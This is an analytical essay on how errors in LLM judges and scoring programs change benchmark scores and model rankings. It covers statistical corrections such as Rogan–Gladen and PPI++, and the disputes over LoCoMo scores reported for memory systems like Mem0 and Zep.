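A grader's specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, depends on the kinds of wrong answer a model writes. In the LoCoMo audit, GPT-4o-mini rejected about 89% of wrong answers with a specific error but only 37% of vague ones. At those rates, it would reject about 89% of a model's wrong answers if all of them were specific, and about 79% if a fifth were vague. A model with vaguer wrong answers would therefore get credit for more of them, only because they were worded less precisely.

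Specificity also tends to drop first when a judge is weak. When Thakur and colleagues compared judges of different quality, the number of correct answers the judges recognised stayed fairly stable as quality fell, but the number of wrong answers they caught fell quickly. With a weak judge, differences in how models word their mistakes can therefore affect scores more.

Formatting habits can have the same effect on measured sensitivity. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint in the prompt made a model answer worse. Its strict parser marked 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 points. All 800 answers were actually correct. The prompt had asked for a source marker after the answer, and the parser treated the marker as part of the answer. The hint changed how often the model added the marker,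 and therefore how many correct answers the parser rejected.

This case compares two conditions for one model, but the same kind of error would arise when comparing two models that write their answers differently. Closest-option matching on MMAD, for example, added more than 20 points to two models' scores and nothing to the other three. FreshQA's two grading modes ranked GPT-4 and ChatGPT in opposite orders, probably because GPT-4 added more disclaimers.

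Agents can lose credit because of how they end a conversation. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined a test in which agents change airline reservations for a simulated customer. On the public leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed one designed for the benchmark by 13 points across nine models. But the scoring program ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent often stopped without formally ending it. The program graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and the rest were recorded as failures.

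When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the two agents tied. Much of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which pass under that rule whenever the database is unchanged. On tasks that require changing the database, the general agent's accuracy still rose from 28% to 33%. Across 27 runs of the two agents, grading all the conversations reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs.

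Liu also found that correcting a grader can change a ranking even when the correction can only raise scores. A new version of the grader for τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, turned some failures into passes but never the reverse. It reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 leaderboard entries and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth, because the fix, though correct, helped some entries more than others.

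### Judges that favour particular models

An LLM judge may also score models differently depending on how closely they resemble it. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) separates this from general leniency. Eleven models that handle images and text each graded conversations by all eleven. From each score, the researchers subtracted the graded model's average across judges and the judge's average across graded models, then added back the overall average. The result measures how much the judge favoured or disfavoured that particular model.

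The judges differed in general leniency, with average scores from .404 to .720. That difference wouldn't affect a ranking if one judge graded every model, but the favouritism that remained after accounting for it would. Every model favoured itself, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained the most, at 12.9 points.

A judge can be strict overall and still lenient towards one model. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges and also one of the models tested. After adjusting for its general strictness and the scores the other judges gave it, the researchers found that Sol scored itself 0.83 points too high, about twice the gap between first and second place. Sol was the only judge to rank itself first, and it scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave 8.15 and 8.29.

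Shared mistakes may be one reason for such favouritism when the judge has no reference answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third expected by chance. A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key marks those shared mistakes correct.

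Kim and colleagues simulated such judges and found that each one inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, sometimes especially those from the same company. It scored stronger models too low because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed itself. A correct reference answer should prevent most of these errors if the judge follows it.

Changing the grader can raise one model's score and lower another's. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether 12 models' written reasoning faithfully reflected how they reached their answers. Switching from an automatic pipeline to a Claude Sonnet judge lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 98.9% to 68.3% and moved it from first place to seventh. The same switch raised OLMo-3.1-32B's score from 71.9% to 81.0% and moved it from ninth to third. If one grader were uniformly stricter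 than the other, both scores would have moved in the same direction. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which ranking is right.

### A measured reversal in MMLU-Pro biology

Researchers need the models' true accuracies to show that a ranking is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key provides them. The paper compares two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges.

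The judges saw the question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, but not the answer key. They had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. To do this, they had to work out the answer themselves, which is much harder than comparing a response with a reference.

The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

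| Subject | True gap | Mistral Large's verdicts | Gemma 4's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was truly ahead of Qwen, with 76.6% against 71.8%. Mistral Large's raw verdicts reversed the order, putting Gemma 3 at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. The 95% interval for the reported gap (Gemma 3 minus Qwen) ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points, so the usual check for statistical noise would have made the wrong order look reliable.

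The judge's error rates explain most of the reversal. Fiedler estimated them on a separate third of the questions.

| Mistral Large on biology | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | .746 | .988 |
| Specificity | .348 | .395 |
| *J* | .094 | .382 |

The judge was very lenient towards both models, accepting more than 60% of their wrong answers. Their order reversed mainly because it rejected about a quarter of Gemma's right answers and only 1% of Qwen's. If it had accepted right answers from Gemma at the same rate as from Qwen, Gemma would be about three points ahead according to the score equation. Fiedler draws attention to the judge's low specificity for Gemma, but that gave Gemma slightly more credit for wrong answers and so worked against the reversal.

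Some of these strict errors may have occurred because the judge applied a different standard from Fiedler's. Fiedler counted a response as correct if its final letter matched the key, while the judge had to assess the reasoning. If Gemma often chose the right letter after thin or flawed reasoning, the judge was following its instructions when it rejected those responses. The study clearly shows that ranking models by a judge's verdicts on their reasoning can give the wrong order for answer accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about judges that compare a short answer with a reference.

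The law results show that the size of a judge's bias can be a poor guide to its effect on a ranking. Mistral Large more than doubled both models' scores, from 33.4% to 72.3% for Gemma and from 30.8% to 69.8% for Qwen, yet the gap between them was almost exactly right. Fiedler attributes this to luck. With *J* at .142 for Gemma and .184 for Qwen, the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and its errors for the two models happened to cancel.

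### Uneven leniency that didn't change the result

Uneven leniency does less harm when the true gap is large. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) compared ways of helping a model write database queries in SQL, using tasks from DABStep, a benchmark about payments data. In one method, the model looked up definitions and rules as it needed them. In another, the researcher pasted the whole manual into the prompt.

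DABStep keeps its reference answers secret, so Ye reconstructed most of them from other people's submissions that the official grader had marked correct. Ye then submitted answers that GLM-5.3 Flash produced with both methods, and compared the official verdicts with those based on the reconstructed references. On the 332 hard tasks with a reconstructed reference, Ye's grading scored the lookup method 5.7 points too high and the pasted manual 3.0 points too high.

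Ye used the benchmark's own scoring code, so the errors came from the reconstructed references. When an answer and its reference have different precision, the code rounds both to the lower precision. If the reference has too few digits, the code can therefore miss an error in the answer's later digits.

The reconstructed grading accepted 19 of the lookup method's 158 wrong answers, or 12%, compared with roughly 4% of the pasted manual's. The lookup method therefore gained more, even though it was the stronger of the two. If the error rates had been equal, the weaker method would have gained more because it had more wrong answers. But the difference in error rates widened the gap by only 2.7 points. Under official grading, the lookup method solved 51.9% of all 378 hard tasks and the pasted manual 18.8%, so the lookup method was still well ahead.

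Ye had official verdicts for only one of the four models in the study and estimated the leniency for the others. The estimate used answers that matched the reference only because of the scorer's tolerance. For the lookup method, 19 of 33 such answers were officially wrong. Applying that rate to the pasted manual predicted an excess of 3.1 points, close to the measured 3.0. Across all four models, the lookup method led three alternatives by 13.7 to 45.5 points, and the estimated corrections changed those leads by between −2.8 and +1.4 points.

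Overly strict grading had caused more trouble earlier in the project. In a 12-task pilot, Ye used a home-made scorer that was harsher than the official one. Under that scorer, the lookup method had a statistically significant advantage, which disappeared under the official rules.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a grader's error rates are known, the score equation can be solved for true accuracy:

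θ = (*p* + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the worked reversal, Model B's corrected accuracy is (.6275 + .80 − 1) ÷ .75 = .57, and Model A's is (.590 + .95 − 1) ÷ .90 = .60. Both match the true values, so the correction puts Model A back ahead of Model B.

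Researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They calibrated the judge separately for each of six models, using 10% of the human votes. The correction reduced the bias in all six estimated win rates. The raw verdicts had put some models in the wrong order, and the corrected scores came closer to the human ranking. But the 95% intervals for the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

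### Why one calibration set may not fit two models

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them would avoid the expense of labelling new responses for every model. Lee and colleagues prove that this works even if the new model is much more or less accurate than the old one, as long as the judge's error rates for right answers and for wrong answers are the same in both sets of responses. They acknowledge that differences in length, style or prompt type could break this assumption.

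When the assumption fails, reusing the rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose a researcher measures the rates on Model A's responses and applies them to Model B's. B's corrected accuracy becomes (.6275 + .95 − 1) ÷ .90, or about .642, while A's stays at .60. The correction increases B's false lead from 3.75 points to about 4.2.

This follows from the formula. With shared error rates, q₀ cancels from the difference between two corrected scores, leaving

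corrected gap = reported gap ÷ *J*

A shared correction divides the gap between two models' scores by *J*. This can undo the shrinkage that equal errors cause, but it can't correct a reversed order, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the gap's sign. When *J* is small, the correction also magnifies the wrong gap.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, Mistral Large's true gap was +4.8 points, but correcting both models with Qwen's error rates moved the measured gap from −12.7 to −33.0. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this confident mistake, but the estimate was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The interval was too wide to be useful because the correction divides by the judge's *J*, which was very close to zero for Gemma.

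Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* differs between the models before sharing a calibration set. In biology the difference was −.289, with an interval well away from zero, so the check would have clearly revealed the problem. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into an 8.9-point lead for Qwen. A clear difference in *J* is therefore a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing them can still distort the comparison when the check finds no such difference.

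### What PPI++ does instead

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts with the judge's average score and subtracts the judge's average error on responses that people have also graded. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's verdicts count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out its formula, which in words is

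estimate = human score on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score on the other responses − judge's score on the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 200 of Model B's responses and mark 58% correct. The judge accepts 64% of the same 200 and 62.75% of the rest. The labelled sample therefore looks slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 58%. With λ = 0.7, it is .58 + 0.7 × (.6275 − .64), or about .571.

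The estimate is the human score when λ is 0 and the ordinary PPI estimate when λ is 1. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate least variable. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, however, becomes less stable when the judge is poor, because its formula divides by *J*.

Formulas from Chen and colleagues give the expected precision for Model B if people label 200 randomly chosen responses and the judge grades another 2,000.

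| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

PPI++ makes the best use of the labels, but its margin is still wider than the three-point gap between Models A and B.

PPI++ also needs labels for every model in the comparison. Fiedler proves that if researchers use one calibration set across models and choose λ to remove the bias, PPI++ becomes identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction and has the same problems. The labelled responses must also be representative of all the model's responses. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled set has a different share of correct answers from the full set, which can easily happen when researchers pick difficult cases to study a judge's mistakes.

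In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ estimated the gap to within about a point of the true value under both judges. In biology it put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead, giving +14.9 points from Mistral Large's verdicts when the true gap was +4.8. Doubling the labels gave +14.2, with an interval from +9.0 to +19.5 that still excluded the true gap. With such a weak judge, PPI++ depends mainly on the labelled questions, so Gemma probably happened to do unusually well on those.

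Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of response. Lee and colleagues suggest separate rates for short and long responses, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its correction that lets the judge's reliability vary between groups. Separate rates for vague and specific answers could correct the kind of leniency found in the LoCoMo audit, but only if researchers already know that vagueness is the problem and label enough examples of each kind.

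According to theoretical work cited in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correcting its bias can save at most half of the human labels. When the cause of an uneven error is known, fixing the grader is usually better than correcting its scores. In the search-agent experiment, deleting the source marker corrected all 646 wrong verdicts without a calibration set.

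## Scores of one benchmark produced by different graders

Two developers can score the same benchmark using different judges, questions and answering models. This happens often with AI memory systems, which store facts from a user's past conversations and retrieve them to answer later questions. Many of their developers report a score on the LoCoMo benchmark, and published scores for one product, Zep, range from 58% to 95%.

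LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations and 1,986 questions about them. To get a score, a developer loads the conversations into a memory system, retrieves stored facts for each question, has a language model write an answer from those facts, and has a grader compare the answer with the reference. A change at any step can affect the score. Most of the figures below come from developers of competing products, who have an interest in the results.

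### Different judges

LoCoMo's original metric was token F1, according to *Synthius-Mem* (2026). Mem0, a company that sells a memory system, added an LLM judge in *Mem0* (2025) and published the judge's prompt. The prompt contains the "generous" wording that may explain why the judge in the LoCoMo audit accepted so many vague answers.

In Mem0's paper, the order of systems can depend on whether answers are scored by token F1 or by the judge. In one category of questions, token F1 ranks Zep (35.74) above LangMem (35.51) and OpenAI's memory feature (34.30). The judge reverses the order, with OpenAI at 63.79, LangMem at 62.23 and Zep at 61.70. The gaps are small, but a company could truthfully advertise either order.

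Later papers set other rules. *CoMem* (2026) has GPT-4o reject any answer that omits something. *Cognis* (2026) has GPT-4 score answers from 0 to 100 and allows answers about time to be off by one. Some developers don't disclose their judge. To compare its system with a published one, *Mnemosyne* (2025) had to guess that the published system's judge was GPT-4o-mini.

Developers also differ in what they do when the judge fails to return a usable label. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) treats the affected benchmark question as unresolved. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* gives zero for anything except the exact label "CORRECT". The judge's raw replies are no longer available, so zeros caused by wrong answers can't be told apart from zeros caused by judge failures.

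### Different questions under the same names

Mem0 left out LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, which a system should recognise as unanswerable, and most developers now report scores on only the other 1,540. Including the 446 can raise or lower a score. It lowers *CoMem*'s score from 48.64% to 38.27%, because the system almost never declines to answer. On *LoCoMo*, a comparison page by the developer Hebb Mind, it raises the score from 73.8% to 77.0%.

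The names of the remaining four categories aren't stable either. An overall score is the average of the category scores, weighted by the number of questions in each, so the published figures reveal which name belongs to which questions. For Mem0's 2025 paper, only one assignment gives the published total:

(282 × 67.13 + 321 × 55.51 + 96 × 51.15 + 841 × 72.93) ÷ 1,540 = 66.88

Applying the same calculation to the scores in Mem0's *Memory Evaluation*, a page of its 2026 documentation, gives a different assignment. Semvec, another memory system, uses a third assignment.

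| Questions in category | Mem0, 2025 | Mem0, 2026 | Semvec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Single-hop |
| 321 | Temporal | Temporal | Multi-hop |
| 96 | Multi-hop | Open-domain | Temporal |
| 841 | Open-domain | Single-hop | Open-domain |

Mem0's "open-domain" score was 72.93 on 841 questions in 2025 and 76.0 on 96 other questions in 2026, so the higher score doesn't necessarily show an improvement. Semvec compares its own "temporal" score with Mem0's, although the two cover different questions.

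### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

In its 2025 paper, Mem0 ran its own product and several rivals on the 1,540 questions, ten times each. The version of Mem0 that stores facts in a graph averaged 68.44%, the basic version 66.88% and Zep 65.99%. Giving the model the entire conversation, with no memory system, scored higher than any of them, at 72.90%.

Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. Zep said Mem0 had assigned both speakers the role of a single user and had put dates in the message text instead of the separate field Zep has for them. Either mistake could plausibly lower accuracy. Zep also complained that Mem0 ran searches one after another, but this affects only speed. Zep's own run scored 75.14%. Zep describes this as 10% better than Mem0, which is a relative difference equal to a lead of 6.7 percentage points.

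Zep's post also carries a notice that an earlier version miscalculated the score. Hebb Mind reports that Zep first claimed 84%, that a separate audit recalculated this as 58.44%, and that Mem0 published a rebuttal. Neither the set-up complaints nor the correction concerned the judge's leniency.

Zep's *The Retrieval Tradeoff* reports a score of 80.32%, with GPT-4o-mini as both answering model and judge, and puts the benchmark's ceiling at about 80%. Zep's 2026 *Agent memory built for production* claims 94.7% on the same 1,540 questions.

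| Zep's score | Source | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 65.99 | Mem0 | Run by Mem0 |
| 84 | Zep, according to Hebb Mind | First claim, later corrected |
| 58.44 | Audit, according to Hebb Mind | Recalculation of the 84 |
| 75.14 | Zep | Zep's corrected score |
| 80.32 | Zep | Retrieves up to 30 facts and 30 summaries per question |
| 94.7 | Zep | Answering model and judge not named |

Zep's score of 94.7% is also above the LoCoMo auditors' limit of 93.6% for a perfect system, so either Zep repeats some of the errors in the reference answers or the judge accepts answers that conflict with the reference answers.

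Zep's page compares its score of 94.7% with 91.6% for Mem0 and adds, "Same reader prompts. Same judge." It doesn't identify the prompts or the judge. The 91.6% and the average of 6,956 tokens of retrieved text listed beside it also appear in Mem0's documentation, so Zep probably copied Mem0's accuracy instead of measuring it again.

Mem0 has since raised its own score to 92.5%. Weighted by the category sizes above, the category scores on Mem0's research page average 93.5%, so either the page contains an error or the questions differed in some unexplained way. When Mem0 compared the products in April 2026, it listed Zep's four smaller retrieval settings at 62% to 78%, but Zep's own post lists them at 69.6% to 80.1%.

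By September 2026, Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* acknowledged that the scores in its LoCoMo table came from different models, judges and retrieval settings. The table still includes Zep's 94.7%, marked "claimed".

### What happened when others reran the tests

Several users couldn't reproduce Mem0's results. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) lists complaints posted on Mem0's code page in May 2025 and January 2026. According to Hebb Mind, one of the users who complained in January got a score of about 0.20 because Mem0's platform had stamped the memories with the current date instead of the date of the conversation. This error was in the stored memories, so a better judge wouldn't have fixed it.

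Semvec reran Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini as both the answering model and the judge and got 67.5%, close to the 66.9% in the Mem0 paper. The rerun covered only 123 questions from one conversation, so its margin of error is about eight points either way.

Memori Labs' *Releasing Our LoCoMo Benchmark Paper* ranks LangMem (78.05%) above Mem0 (62.47%), whereas in Mem0's paper LangMem trailed Mem0 by almost nine points. The most informative comparison is between the scores for giving the model the entire conversation, because this method has no memory system that a rival could set up badly. It scores 87.52% in Memori's table and 72.90% in Mem0's paper. The 14.6-point difference must come from the answering model, its prompt, the grading or the choice of questions. Memori Labs' *LoCoMo Benchmark Experiments* names GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, which may account for much of the difference.

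Comparing two reports' whole-conversation baselines is therefore a useful way to check whether their other scores can be compared. If the baselines differ by 15 points, the scores for memory systems aren't comparable either.

### How much of the difference comes from the judge

Hebb Mind isolated the effect of the judge's prompt by grading one set of answers twice with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hebb Mind's own strict prompt, which requires all or all but one of the items in a list, gave a score of 73.8%, while a prompt copied from Mem0's public code gave 77.9%. The 4.1-point difference corresponds to about 63 answers.

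The difference between the two grading prompts is enough to change the ranking. Hebb Mind notes that its system scores above Zep's 75.14% under the lenient prompt and below it under the strict one. It recommends treating the two systems as tied, which is a fair conclusion from a developer that could have published only the higher score.

Other choices changed scores more. In Zep's experiments, changing only how much the system retrieved raised accuracy from 69.62% to 80.32%. The prompt's 4.1-point effect is also too small to explain Mem0's rise from 66.88% to 91.6%, though the prompt did change between those two scores. According to Hebb Mind, Mem0's newer prompt accepts a date within 14 days of the reference and a list with one correct item. The prompt in the 2025 paper requires the same date or time period and has no rule for lists. Hebb Mind labels the judge for both of Mem0's scores as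 "mem0's", which makes its own 11-point lead over the 2025 result look like a like-for-like comparison when it isn't.

Changing the judge model can also leave the top-ranked method unchanged. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) had four models grade the same answers from three methods on 100 LoCoMo questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest and DeepSeek V3.2 the most lenient, but all four ranked the same method first. Its lead over the runner-up was barely statistically significant, so this is modest evidence that the order would hold on the full benchmark.

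### Old and new scores after a change of grader

AutoMem, another memory system, shows what can happen when a developer corrects a scoring program and publishes both results. For the 1,540 ordinary questions, the program matched strings and dates and used no LLM judge. In AutoMem's *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)*, its developer, Jack Arturo, describes two faults found in March 2026:

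- For questions about time, the program looked for dates in the question when it should have looked in the answer. After the fix, the score for these questions rose from 22.2% to 92.06%.
- The adversarial questions have no reference answer, so the program searched each response for an empty string. Every response contains one, so they all passed. A GPT-4o judge later accepted 427 of the 446.

Arturo replaced a published score of 90.53% with 89.27% on 233 questions from two conversations and 87.56% on all 1,986 questions. The smaller set has no adversarial questions. Excluding them from the full set leaves 1,312 correct answers (1,739 − 427) out of 1,540, or 85.2%, so the two chosen conversations were about four points easier. Arturo's claim to beat the previous best score of 88.24% depends on the easier set.

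The difference between the old and new scores doesn't measure the effect of the repair. If AutoMem had scored 22.2% on the full set's 321 questions about time, it could have reached at most 87.4% overall, even with every other answer marked correct. The 90.53% must therefore come from a different run. Still, publishing the counts for each category makes this check possible, and few of Arturo's competitors do it.

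Haas and colleagues added numerical ranges to SimpleQA and published Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score with and without them on the same questions. This comparison is cleaner because only the grading standard differed.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same public grader. GPT-4o-mini partly serves as that grader for LoCoMo. In November 2026, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* still used it to grade answers written by GPT-6 Luna, a far newer model. Keeping the same grader makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, but it also preserves the grader's mistakes, such as accepting vague answers. A grader that never changes is also easier to exploit, because developers can learn which answers it accepts.

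Two scores graded by a model with the same name may come from different versions of it. AutoMem warns that "gpt-4o" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version, and recommends naming a dated one. But if OpenAI withdraws the dated version, nobody can grade a new system in the same way. A judge with downloadable weights avoids that problem, though it will have errors of its own.

Regrading stored responses isolates the grader's effect on the score, as Hebb Mind's two scores show. It would also let a benchmark replace a bad judge and still compare new results with old ones, because the new judge could grade the old responses. This works only if developers publish those responses. *Eywa* (2026) keeps everything a second grader needs for each item: the question, reference answer, response, retrieved text and label. LoCoMo's conversations are invented, so privacy is no reason to withhold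 the responses.

Regrading can't correct for how the responses were generated. In 2025, Mem0 prompted the answering model to use fewer than five or six words, and answers that short show little about how a judge would treat long ones.

Publishing both a strict and a lenient score takes little more work than publishing one. If one system is ahead under both, readers don't have to decide which standard is right. If the order changes, they have to choose a standard or treat the systems as tied. A system's true accuracy may still fall outside the range between its two scores, because strict and lenient judges may both reject a correct response when the reference answer is wrong.

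Human checks can catch such errors if the checkers read the conversation as well as the reference. Each system needs its own sample, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. A check can also leave out questions it should cover. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds a new kind of question and new judging instructions to LoCoMo, but penfieldlabs points out that it measured the judge's agreement with people only on the new questions, not on the 1,540 it inherits.

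The main objection to checking accepted answers by hand is the labour. Suppose people read 200 accepted answers from each of two systems and find about 5% of them wrong. The margin of error on the difference between the two error rates is about 4.3 points, wider than the 3.1 points between Zep's 94.7% and Mem0's 91.6%. Reducing it to two points would take about 900 answers from each system. A small sample can still reveal a very lenient judge, but it is not enough to rank two systems with such close scores.

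### What a score report should state

Penfieldlabs asks developers to disclose how they loaded the conversations, the embedding model (which helps to find relevant memories), the answer prompt, the judge and its prompt, the number of runs and the standard deviation. That list leaves out the answering model and the set of questions, both of which can move a LoCoMo score by ten points or more. For the grading itself, a report should state at least:

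1. which questions count towards the score, and which version of the reference answers it uses
2. the answering model and its full prompt
3. the judge's exact version, settings and full prompt
4. how the score treats replies that the program can't read
5. the number of runs, and what the margin of error covers
6. where to find the responses and verdicts

Mem0's *Memory Evaluation* reports a score of 91.6% on LoCoMo. Comparing that score with the list is a fair test, because the company provides more than many of its rivals do.

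| Item | What Mem0 provides | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and references | Four category scores, which fit the usual 1,540 questions, but instructions that mention "~300 questions". No version of the references | Partly |
| Answering model and prompt | A prompt in the public code, but no named model | Partly |
| Judge | A prompt in the public code. The model is "configurable" and the page doesn't name the one used | Partly |
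| Unreadable replies | Nothing | No |
| Runs and margin | ±1 point for "judge inconsistency", but no number of runs | Partly |
| Responses and verdicts | A format for saving them, but no link to those behind the 91.6% | No |

The ±1 point covers only the judge giving different verdicts on the same answers. With 1,540 questions, chance in which questions the benchmark includes would add about ±1.4 points even if the questions were independent, which they aren't, because they come from only ten conversations. When *CoMem* allowed for this, the interval around its 4.8-point lead over another method ran from 1.3 to 8.3 points.

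Outsiders also can't rebuild the tested system, because the score is for Mem0's managed platform, which has features missing from its open-source version. This makes it more important for Mem0 to publish the saved responses. Mem0's evaluation program already records the answering model, response, judge model and verdict for each question, so the company could fill most of the gaps in the table without running a new experiment.
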